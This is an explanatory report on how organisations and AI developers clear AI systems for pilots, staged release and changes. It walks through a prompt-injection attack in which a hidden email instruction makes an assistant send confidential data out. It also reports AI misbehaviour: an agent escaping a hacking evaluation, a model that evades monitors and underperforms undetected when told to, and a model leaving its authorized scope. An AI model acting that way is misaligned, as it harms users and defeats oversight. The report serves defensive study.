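As with the tests before go-live, the team should record its criteria before the pilot starts. The Mondaq guidance recommends that the contract specify who evaluates the agent, on which data, over what period and against which human or software baseline. The contract should also cover transactions that fail or that the parties exclude. Otherwise a supplier could remove every document on which the assistant crashed and report a much lower error rate for the rest.

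The guidance separates problems that the supplier may repair and retest from events that must pause or end the pilot. For the mail assistant, a plan could contain these rules:

- Use may grow from 50 to 250 employees if no confidential message reaches a shared folder, the upper bound on the summary error rate is below 4%, and staff notice all 20 incidents that the security team plants.
- The pilot pauses if a planted incident goes unnoticed for a day, or if the supplier changes the model. It resumes after a repair and a successful retest.
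- The pilot ends if company data leaves by any route, or if the red team makes the assistant send something.
- The red team attacks ten pilot mailboxes in the second and fourth weeks and revises its messages after each failure.
- All pilot accounts expire on day 30 unless the authorizing official signs a new decision.

The planned attacks provide evidence that the pilot might otherwise lack. They test the model, the real employees who see the altered summaries, and the usual security staff who receive the alarms. The red team can limit the danger by planting dummy files and aiming its hidden instructions only at those. It should run these attacks in addition to the sandbox tests that precede the pilot.

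A pause also affects the count of clean documents. If the team repairs the assistant on day 20, the clean documents from before the repair reflect an older version, and the team can count them only if it has good evidence that the repair did not make anything worse.

Contracts can help enforce the rules. The guidance recommends barring the supplier from expanding the agent's uses, access, integrations or autonomy without the customer's written approval. It also warns that contract terms mostly decide who pays for a failure and do not prevent one. The ban therefore also needs technical enforcement, such as credentials that the customer controls.

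*Statement 35* of the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's technical standard requires government agencies to release AI systems in phases, for example by starting with a subset of users or splitting traffic between the old version and the new one. Agencies must also verify that the whole system is ready, including its code, model and data, and record why they are deploying or updating it. They are expected to understand what automatic model updates would do in production and whether those updates can be switched off.

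*Statement 35* doesn't specify how large each phase should be or what results an agency must see before starting the next one. An agency could release a system to 1% of users on Monday and to everyone on Tuesday and still call the roll-out phased. The written criteria therefore have to set both the phase sizes and the required results.

### How pilots become permanent

A pilot can turn into normal operation without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the mail assistant is approved for a test with 50 people, and every user invites one new colleague a month. The number of users doubles each month, and all 5,000 employees have access within seven months. Each invitation seems too small to need a review, so the approval still describes a test with 50 people.

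Dependence has a similar effect. After six months, a department may have stopped training people to sort its mail by hand, so switching off the assistant would disrupt its work. The official could easily have refused full use at the start, but now has to weigh that disruption against a risk that is uncertain. The temporary precautions may also lapse, for example if the reviewer who checked 1,000 summaries in the first month returns to other work and nobody replaces them.

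If a pilot's accounts expire by default on its end date, the people who want to continue have to present their evidence, whereas if the accounts stay open, somebody worried about the risk has to start the argument. The Mondaq guidance likewise advises that the move from pilot to deployment should never be automatic. An official can still extend a pilot that has produced too little evidence. But without a stated reason and plan, a series of extensions amounts to a go-live clearance without the evidence for one, so the official should state each time what is missing and how the extra weeks will provide it.

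### Microsoft Recall

Recall is a Windows feature that regularly takes snapshots of the screen so users can search for anything they have seen. According to Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), the company introduced it on 20 May 2024 and planned a broad preview on its new Copilot+ computers for 18 June.

Security researchers attacked Windows Recall before that date. Kevin Beaumont warned that a few lines of code could steal a user's entire PC history, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Reverses Windows Recall* (2024). iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that Alexander Hagenah released TotalRecall, a tool to show that attackers could extract the snapshots from an unencrypted database.

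In early June Microsoft announced that Recall would be off by default, require users to prove their presence before searching, and encrypt its search index. On 13 June it withdrew the broad preview and said Recall would go first to members of the Windows Insider Program, who test unfinished versions of Windows. ABC News' *Microsoft delays controversial AI Recall feature on new Windows computers* calls them "expert early adopters", so they are suited to finding technical faults but are a poor sample of ordinary customers.

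Recall's limited release began on 22 November 2024 for Windows Insiders whose computers had Snapdragon processors, and widened on 6 December to those with AMD and Intel processors. In *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024), Microsoft invited security researchers to examine the new design through a bug bounty, a programme that pays for reports of weaknesses. It also listed known faults, including that Recall might save a website the user had excluded if the site appeared in a split screen. Microsoft said it widens many test features gradually while it monitors feedback, but the post named no result that Recall had to achieve before general release.

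That release came on 25 April 2025. Axios' *Microsoft makes delayed AI Recall feature available* (2025) reports that it followed months of delays and significant security changes. Microsoft spread the release over about a month and postponed it in the European Economic Area. Its announcement, *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025), declared the "general availability" of a feature it still called "Recall (preview)". Microsoft had decided to release the feature, but customers could not tell from the label whether testing was over.

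Almost a year later, Hagenah published TotalRecall Reloaded, which extracts data from the redesigned version. An April 2026 entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Microsoft's AI-Powered Recall Feature Still Exposes Sensitive User Data Despite Security Overhaul*, locates the flaws in how Recall delivers data. Speaking about the protected store, Hagenah told reporters that "the vault is real, but the trust boundary ends too early", according to PC Gamer. Microsoft denies that the bypass is a vulnerability.

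The staged release gave Microsoft time to replace a design that outsiders had broken within weeks. But months of ordinary use would probably not have exposed the later route, because someone had to look for it. The disagreement also shows why release criteria should include claims precise enough to test. The two sides could interpret "Recall protects your snapshots" differently, but one experiment would have settled whether "no other program on the computer can obtain a snapshot" was true.

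Microsoft is now testing Context Vault, a more limited alternative to Recall, according to TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall*. Users add files to it by hand, and it takes no automatic screenshots, so an attacker who broke in would find only what the user had chosen to store. But it can use cloud AI, whereas Recall processes its snapshots on the user's own computer.

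## Which changes to a cleared system need a new clearance?

A staged expansion controls only the number of users. Meanwhile, a supplier may release a new model, a department may ask for another tool, and employees may find uses that nobody reviewed. A clearance covers one configured system and one stated use, so each of these changes can leave an organisation with a system or use that no official has approved.

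*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) defines a deployment by six elements: the model, its data, the actions it can take, the role of people, the technical controls and the intended use. It also ties permission to a jurisdiction, so approval in one country would not carry over to another. The paper proposes a certification scheme, but its list is a useful check on any request described as "just an update".

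A change needs a new decision if it makes possible a harm that the official did not accept, or if it undermines evidence on which the clearance depends. Other changes, such as correcting a spelling mistake in a menu, can go ahead without one. A workable rule has to let most changes through, because if every change required a full review, a team that installs security patches each week would stop installing them or install them without requesting a review.

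### How scope grows

Adding people who do the same work with the same access mostly gives the system more chances to fail, which a staged expansion can handle. Adding a new kind of user can change the threat. If the company opens its document assistant to customers, anyone can register and attack it directly. A new kind of user can also change who has to decide on the clearance. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a system that monitors buildings on an Air Force base. Depending on who uses it, the system could fall under the official for civil engineering, the official for security forces, or both.

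Adding more sensitive data to a system raises the possible loss, even if failures don't become more likely. NIST rates a complex system by its most sensitive part, so adding a store of merger plans can raise the rating of a system that otherwise holds ordinary documents. Carroll describes a stricter rule for military systems, under which a system that starts to process a protected class of intelligence needs a second authorization from the intelligence community, even if a defence official has already approved it.

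New tools matter most when they let the system change something. An assistant that can only read documents may give one employee a false answer. If it can also edit documents, an instruction hidden in one file could make it copy that instruction into others, where it could affect later readers.

Untrusted inputs can arrive without any change to the AI system. Suppose the purchasing department starts saving suppliers' brochures in the general document store. The model, prompt and permissions stay the same, but outsiders can now write text that the assistant will read. A review process that starts only when engineers change the software would miss this.

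Reducing human approval can make theft easier, although it often looks like a way to save time. If clerks stop checking payments of up to 500 dollars, an attacker can split a theft of 20,000 dollars into 40 payments. The official therefore has to reconsider the daily limit as well as the size of a single payment.

A new model version needs fresh attack tests even if it is better at its work. Zou and colleagues found that a model's capability is a poor guide to how well it resists attacks.

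The supplier may also change the system without telling its customers. NIST warns that an external service may change rapidly and that customers may have little control over the provider. The usual checks, such as testing before deployment, may then be impractical. NIST gives customers four options: add compensating controls, accept more risk, find a more trustworthy provider, or do without the service.

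A changed default setting can have the same effect as a new permission. Willison, a developer who writes about the security of language models, reports that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in its programming agent Claude Code for three subscription plans. A company whose clearance relies on programmers approving each command would have to check whether Claude Code still requires their approval under the new default. Companies can reduce unexpected changes by locking the model version and settings where the supplier allows it. They can also run the same test questions every day and investigate when the answers change.

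Finally, the purpose can change while everything else stays the same. The document assistant's clearance excludes decisions about employees. If a manager asks it to summarise complaints about a member of staff before a dismissal hearing, the software works as it did in the review, but a wrong summary could now lead to somebody losing their job.

### An assistant that gains one permission at a time

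The document assistant is cleared to search internal documents for 900 employees. It cannot send anything, and testers have confirmed that its answers do not cause a browser to contact outside addresses. Suppose the company extends it twice in the first half of 2027.

In January the assistant works as reviewed. An attacker would have to get a document into the company's store, and an instruction hidden in it could at worst produce a misleading answer.

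In March the company lets the assistant read employees' incoming email, so that employees can ask it what a supplier wrote about a delivery date. Any outsider can now get text into the model's input by emailing an employee. The request looks harmless because employees read this mail anyway and the assistant still can't send or change anything.

In May employees are tired of copying the assistant's drafts into their mail program, and they ask for it to send routine replies itself. This looks small too. Employees send email every day, the company approved its mail system years ago, and the assistant already writes the drafts. With this permission in place, the following attack works:

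1. An attacker sends a sales employee a question about a delivery. Below it, in white letters on a white background, is an instruction to find the newest list of confidential discounts and send it to an outside address.
2. The employee asks the assistant to answer the morning's routine mail.
3. The model processes the employee's request and the attacker's message as one run of text, and follows both.
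4. The search service checks whether the employee may open the discount list. The employee may, so the service returns it.
5. The assistant emails the list to the attacker.

Every control from the original clearance worked. The permission check gave the correct result because the employee was allowed to read the list, and it had also been correct for all 36 million pairs in the test. The image filter had nothing to remove. Even if only 1 in 1,000 such messages succeeded, an attacker who wrote to all 900 employees would have a 59% chance of at least one theft.

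Applying a published rule of thumb would have identified the problem in May. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that cause such an agent to send out the private data.

| Month | Private data | Text from outsiders | Way to send data out | Worst result of a hidden instruction |
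|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Yes | Rarely | No | A misleading answer |
| March | Yes | Yes | No | A misleading answer, and any outsider can attempt it |
| May | Yes | Yes | Yes | Theft of any document the employee can open |

The order of the steps does not matter. If the company had allowed sending in March and reading outside email in May, the May change would have made the theft possible. A rule that requires review only for new powers to act would not have covered that change, so reviewers have to check the whole combination after each change.

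Willison cites dozens of attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route by which the data left. In one case, a single connector for the programming platform GitHub had all three abilities, since it could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish proposed changes. Willison considers the danger greatest when users combine tools from different sources, because no supplier has reviewed the combination. He also distrusts products advertised as stopping 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying.

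Willison's test covers only theft of data, so passing it is not enough for a clearance. A payment agent that reads invoices can lose money without access to any secrets, and an agent that edits files can destroy them without sending anything.

To approve the change in May, the company needs a control that stops the assistant from combining outside mail, file search and sending. Once the assistant has read outside mail, software outside the model could disable sending and file search for the rest of the session. Alternatively, the assistant could keep writing drafts for employees to send after checking the text, recipient and attachments. Limiting replies to the original sender would not help, because the sender may be the attacker.

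### Official tests for a significant change

For US federal systems, NIST defines a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". The definition can cover every kind of change described above, but someone has to decide whether an effect is likely and substantive, and the people who want the change are often the first to do so. A project team could argue in good faith in March that reading email barely affects security, since the assistant still cannot act on what it reads.

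The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) uses the same definition for cloud services. It assesses a service once so that many agencies can use the results. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) divides changes into categories with different duties for the provider:

| Category | Example | Provider's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Regular software patches | No formal notice |
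| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal customer data to new services | Notice within 10 business days after the change |
| Transformative | A new AI feature that uses federal customer data differently, for example to train a model | Initial plans 30 business days ahead, final plans 10 business days ahead, and notices within 5 business days after completion and after verification |
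| Change of certification class | A move to a different class of FedRAMP certification | A new assessment |

Notices must include an analysis of the business or security impact and the name of the person who approved the change. In an emergency, providers may make the change first and supply the documents later.

For the first three categories, the provider does not normally need government permission. FedRAMP (2025) expected agency officials to account for the risk of such changes when they authorize a service, and FedRAMP (2026) says the process still requires strict change management. The provider also classifies its own changes and must keep records of how it did so, but FedRAMP sees those records only if it asks for them.

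Thirty business days' notice, about six weeks, usually gives an agency that uses a cloud-based assistant enough time to repeat the main tests. But the provider may announce an adaptive change up to two weeks after completing it. An agency whose own clearance requires a new decision for each new model should therefore keep new models switched off until an official approves them. Otherwise employees could use an unreviewed model before anyone in the agency hears of it.

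Providers have been able to adopt the rules since 4 July 2026. They become binding on existing certifications from 1 January 2027, but services under the older of FedRAMP's two procedures have a grace period until 1 June. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that FedRAMP intends to keep its 2026 rules valid until the end of 2028.

The European Union's AI Act uses a different test for high-risk systems. They need a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

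Customers can also take on duties under the Act. If a company uses a general assistant to rank job applicants, the new purpose can make the system high-risk and the company legally its provider. These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

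US banks have less guidance on this question. In April 2026 their regulators replaced long-standing model risk guidance that required banks to validate models before use and document decisions about changes. Srivastava reports that a footnote in the new guidance, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI. SR 26-2 therefore doesn't cover whether a bank needs a new clearance to give an assistant access to outside email, although the bank's other security duties still apply.

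### Changes approved in advance

An official can also approve some changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that contain AI, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the risks and benefits. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

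The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider specified in advance and that the original assessment covered do not count as substantial modifications.

A company could write such a plan for its document assistant. For example, the official might allow the platform team to install a new version of the same supplier's model under four conditions:

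- A red team attacks the new version 300 times with attacks developed against it, and the upper bound on the success rate stays below 5%.
- The tests of permissions and outside contact pass again.
- The new version gets no additional tools, data or users.
- The team can restore the old version within an hour.

Each security test needs new attacks, because attackers adapt to a system's defences. A medical device maker that measures errors on X-ray images can keep one well-chosen test set for longer, because patients do not try to defeat the device.

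Pre-approval suits changes that an organisation expects to make often and can test in a standard way. It does not suit letting a system that only reads email start sending it, because sending email can cause a new kind of harm. An official who approved that change in advance would be accepting a risk that nobody had examined.

### The same software for a different mission

Under US federal rules, software needs a separate authorization to operate (ATO) if another unit uses it for a different mission, with different staff and procedures. Carroll explains that officials assess people, processes and technology together, for a particular purpose. She says programme managers and contractors often wrongly assume that an approved software list or another programme's ATO covers them.

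The rule makes sense for the document assistant. Suppose the personnel department wants to use it to check facts in disciplinary cases. The tests of the search service and the image filter still apply if the software and settings are unchanged. But the original reviewers assumed that a reader who received a strange answer would open the source document and lose a few minutes. Nobody has tested whether personnel officers would notice a false summary under time pressure, or worked out what the employee could do about one.

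A new decision may need only a partial review. Carroll notes that programs built for a platform the government has already secured can inherit more than 80% of their required controls from it. Reviewers can then concentrate on the data, the users and the consequences of a mistake.

The rule also causes delay and duplicate work. Carroll proposes that a valid ATO from one military or intelligence official should normally let the whole service use the system, except for excluded high-risk missions. She would pair this with continuous automated attacks on the system. Such attacks on an AI system could reveal a technical weakness, but they would not show how people in a new role use its answers.

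### Which evidence survives a change?

When a new decision is necessary, the team has to know which tests to repeat. Srivastava's R-BED gives each piece of evidence its own record. The record states the exact versions and conditions of the test, its date and owner, when the evidence needs review, and which parts of the system it depends on. Each dependency is critical, relevant or peripheral, and each change is a patch, minor or major. The default effects are:

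| Evidence depends on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To a relevant degree | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripherally | No effect | No effect | Review |

"No effect" means the team records the change and does nothing else. "Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the evidence can support the existing clearance until a stated deadline, but not any expansion. "Invalid" means the evidence no longer supports the claim, which becomes unresolved. If the clearance depends on evidence that needs a retest or is invalid, the official must reconsider the clearance.

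For example, a refund agent being piloted on 5% of support tickets could keep running after a minor model update while the team repeats the tests. The team would have to finish the tests before expanding the pilot to 20% of tickets.

Srivastava applies the method to four hypothetical changes to his refund agent. As before, the system and its results are invented.

| Change | Test of refunds over the limit | Monitoring drill | Test of account data | Drill for detection speed | Claim that becomes unresolved |
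|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch to the system prompt | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | None |
| Minor change to the control on account queries | No effect | No effect | Retest | No effect | None |
| Minor model update | Retest | No effect | Review | No effect | None |
| Major model change | Invalid | Review | Retest | No effect | The server rejects refunds over the limit |

The last row is surprising because a new model should not invalidate that result. The claim is that the server rejects such refunds whatever the model writes, and the testers forced the requests through without relying on the model's judgement. Srivastava says the dependencies are illustrative assumptions that he reconstructed to match a table in his longer specification. In practice, the owner of each record should have to explain every dependency. A team that declares too many will waste time repeating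 tests whose results cannot change, and one that declares too few will rely on outdated results. When a record lists no dependencies, R-BED requires a retest after any change larger than a patch.

Somebody also has to judge how big a change is. A supplier's version number is a weak guide, since an update from 4.1 to 4.2 may change how a model responds to hidden instructions more than an update from 4 to 5.

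Srivastava admits that the method does not account for how many small changes add up, and he leaves each organisation to set its own limit. If each patch to a prompt has a 1% chance of weakening a safeguard, the chance that at least one of 50 patches has done so is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Evidence with only a relevant dependency on the prompt would still count as unaffected. Even where the dependency is critical and each patch leads to a review, the reviewer may look only at the latest edit and find nothing wrong.

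A simple remedy is to compare the current system with the version the testers examined, not with last week's version. Reviewers might then see that fifty small edits have together removed half of the prompt's safety instructions. An expiry date also limits how long changes can accumulate. Srivastava suggests that clearances last at most 90 days for the risks that need the closest monitoring and 365 days for the least urgent, although he did not derive these figures from data.

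The method prevents careless reuse of old evidence, but it doesn't provide evidence about new dangers. When the document assistant becomes able to send email, the tests of permissions and image filtering can remain valid. The important claim is now that the assistant cannot send confidential text to an outsider, and no record exists for that claim. The team has to write the claim and test it before the official can decide.

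### Approval that scales with authority

A proposal from September 2026 would tie the amount of scrutiny to what a system is allowed to do. In FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, the consultant Gleb Tsipursky describes three levels for federal agencies:

- **Advisory systems** read approved information and make suggestions, and a person acts on them. Ordinary controls on data, privacy and accuracy are enough.
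- **Bounded agents** take reversible actions in a narrow environment. They need short-lived credentials, minimal access, complete logs and approval before they reach more important systems.
- **Consequential agents** can run code in live systems, send messages outside without review, alter important records or make decisions with serious effects. They need independent evaluation, strong isolation, continuous monitoring, quick withdrawal of credentials and a rehearsed response to incidents.

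Each agent would have an "authority statement" listing its credentials, network access, data, permission to run code, ways of communicating externally, and the actions it can take without approval. Officials would approve any increase in that authority as deliberately as they approve access to a sensitive system.

Tsipursky cites a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent escaped from a test of its hacking abilities and took about 17,600 actions over several days, many of which failed, before it found a route that worked. The case shows how dangerous excessive access can be, although it happened in an evaluation, not in an agency's daily work. Tsipursky helps organisations adopt AI, so he has a commercial interest in rules that encourage adoption, and his article includes no test of the ladder.

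The ladder would have stopped the May change to the document assistant, because sending mail without review moves the assistant from the lowest level to the highest. It would not have required a review in March, when the assistant gained new inputs but no new authority. If the company had allowed sending first, the ladder would not have required another review when outside email was added, even though that addition would have made the theft possible. The authority statement should therefore also list the sources of text that outsiders can influence.

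It also needs the model's version. Tsipursky himself cites OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. A model change can therefore matter even when an agent's permissions stay the same, because a more capable model can do more damage with them.

### A decision table for changes

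The following table combines these approaches for an organisation that has no official rule to follow. If several rows apply, the strictest one decides.

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| Routine patch that does not affect the model, prompt, permissions or a control | Record it; no new decision |
| More users in the same role, with the same access | Follow the approved expansion plan; without one, ask for a new decision |
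| New model version or changed supplier setting | Retest before switching; new clearance unless an approved change plan covers it |
| Different kind of user or more sensitive data | New clearance, after retesting permissions and recalculating the worst loss |
| New source of text that outsiders can write | New clearance, after attacks through that source |
| New tool, write access or less human approval | New clearance, after tests of limits outside the model |
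| Any change that completes the combination of private data, outsiders' text and a way to send data out | Do not allow it until a tested control outside the model blocks the theft |
| New purpose | New clearance, even if the software is identical |
| Many small changes since the last review | Compare with the tested version and treat the total as one change |

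## How do AI developers decide on limited or general release of a new model?

A company that clears an AI system for its own use can list the tools, data and people involved, but the developer of the underlying model can't, because customers will connect the model to their own tools and data. The developer also has to consider what the model would let other people do that they cannot do now. If a payment agent obeys a hidden instruction, one company loses money, but a model that finds unknown flaws in a common web browser could help an attacker reach anyone who uses that browser, including people who never used the model or agreed to any risk.

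The developer also has different controls. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen inputs and outputs with classifiers (programs that flag forbidden content), watch accounts for abuse, and choose who gets access. It can also withdraw the model, as long as the model runs only on servers the developer controls. It loses most of these options if it publishes the model's files for anyone to download.

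Twelve developers have published rules for deciding how to release a model, often called frontier safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by a research nonprofit that evaluates models, lists features that many of them share, including set times for tests, conditions for halting development, and internal and external oversight. The frameworks concentrate on catastrophic harm, so a model can satisfy one and still leak a customer's documents. A developer's release decision therefore doesn't replace the customer's own security clearance.

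### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is meant to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of capability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold could significantly increase an existing danger, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected computers. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger.

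In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The 2025 text added that OpenAI would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified which safeguards would be good enough.

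At OpenAI, staff put the test results in a Capabilities Report and the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that the leadership can decide without the advisory group.

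In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). It applies to models above legal thresholds for computing power. The Preparedness Framework, which remains the basis for OpenAI's own decisions, has no such threshold and may define catastrophic risk differently.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

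Stelling and colleagues examined the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025. Under that version, staff sent a capabilities report and a safeguards report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving training and deployment decisions. Anthropic shared the decisions with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board.

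Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026 with version 3, which relies on Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps and drops the earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A rival's progress can therefore change the decision even if the model and its safeguards stay the same, and if two level companies both followed this rule, neither would pause. Stelling and colleagues had already found several developers measuring risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards collectively.

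Google DeepMind tests its models against Critical Capability Levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how alert thresholds reduce the number of tests. If a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular test will not reach the critical level. This works only if capability grows slowly enough between tests.

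It is harder to tell who decides on releases at DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues found a reference to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to DeepMind's framework, but nothing on whether those bodies advise or oversee. They gave DeepMind 12% for risk governance, compared with 35% for OpenAI and 49% for Anthropic.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra are the most detailed public example of a release under one of these frameworks.

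| Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, and pauses internal Astra work that does not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | It announces that it paused some training for two weeks and is still holding back its largest planned run |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It places Astra at the Critical level and judges the safeguards sufficient for release |
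| 3 September | It begins releasing Astra in stages |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company acted on early results before it was sure of them. This is sensible for a dangerous capability, since a week of unnecessary restrictions does less harm than a week of unprotected work with a Critical model.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence behind the final rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the training data included material from the test, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials led by experts, Astra built an attack that took control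 of a computer when its browser opened a file.

These results are strong evidence of capability. The evidence that the safeguards work is necessarily weaker, because it consists of failed attacks. OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause harm. An attacker could misuse it, or it could take harmful actions that nobody authorized.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But a determined attacker could keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 83%. The attacker would then still have to get past the classifiers and account monitoring, so the release decision depends on how well all these safeguards work together.

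To test for unauthorized actions, OpenAI gave Sol and Astra very hard hacking tasks in a simulation and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. With its production safeguards off, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In another test, OpenAI watched what the model did after an automatic reviewer blocked an action. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

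OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI had to push the model into this behaviour, and found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. But the finding weakens the evidence from a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in that simulation, and some of the difference could come from behaviour the monitors missed.

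OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the standard in its framework, which has no numerical threshold. The 2025 framework had also not yet specified the safeguards for a Critical model, so OpenAI worked out the detailed requirements in the weeks when it already had the model and wanted to release it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company needed an approach beyond the existing framework. The delays show that the process could hold up work the company wanted to do, but outsiders can't compare the results with a limit set before the tests.

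### Who got access, and when

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for security work. Paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The strongest cyber features had a separate schedule, starting with a small group of testers, and a tier called Daybreak Blue was to get them next.

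Customers can use the same model in different configurations. OpenAI notes that its published results on the new V8 test are for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, not the default version. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk get a version that refuses a broader range of requests.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that it went to selected customers in Daybreak Red, a tier for authorized work such as penetration testing. All approved Daybreak Red customers were to get access in the following weeks.

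Other developers have restricted access. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares the release with Anthropic's earlier decision to restrict its model Mythos, whose capabilities had drawn regulators' attention. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted access at first. A developer can also reverse a release, as Anthropic did when it suspended Claude Fable 5 after the June launch.

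OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, entirely. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that it had held the model back, and said it does this when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Staying within scope was one of the main improvements OpenAI had reported for GPT-6 Astra, so even a new version in the same family needs its own tests.

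Models also need review after release. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to the safety document it had published with Astra. The appendix covers "dots", always-on agents powered by the model. OpenAI says dots build on existing capabilities, but an agent that runs all day can take more actions unsupervised than a chatbot that waits for questions, so the earlier evidence may not cover it.

### The case for staged access

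The main argument for staged access is that defenders can repair flaws before attackers get a tool to find them. CNA reports, citing OpenAI, that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated high severity. The model also helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. OpenAI sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs. An attacker who got a similar model months later could no longer use the repaired flaws against updated computers.

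This benefit depends on how quickly people make and install repairs. Volunteers maintain much of the world's free software, and they may need months to check several hundred reports that arrive at once. Many computers also run old versions for years. If a developer widens access on a fixed schedule, attackers may get the model while the flaws can still be exploited. The developer could instead wait until the maintainers have repaired a stated share of the serious flaws.

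Limiting the number of users works better for a hacking tool than for a company's pilot because the danger comes from the tool's users, while the attacker in a pilot is usually an outsider. Choosing users carefully keeps the tool from most attackers, unless they deceive the developer or steal an approved account.

Limited release protects less as the group of approved customers grows. If each customer has a 0.5% chance per year of losing control of its account to a criminal, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 22% with 50 customers and over 99% with 1,000. These figures are invented and treat the accounts as independent, but they show why a developer also has to monitor approved users and be able to cut off an account quickly.

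Staged access disadvantages people outside the first group. A small hospital or a volunteer software project may need a defensive tool as much as a bank but find it harder to pass the vetting. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

### Tests and training need clearance too

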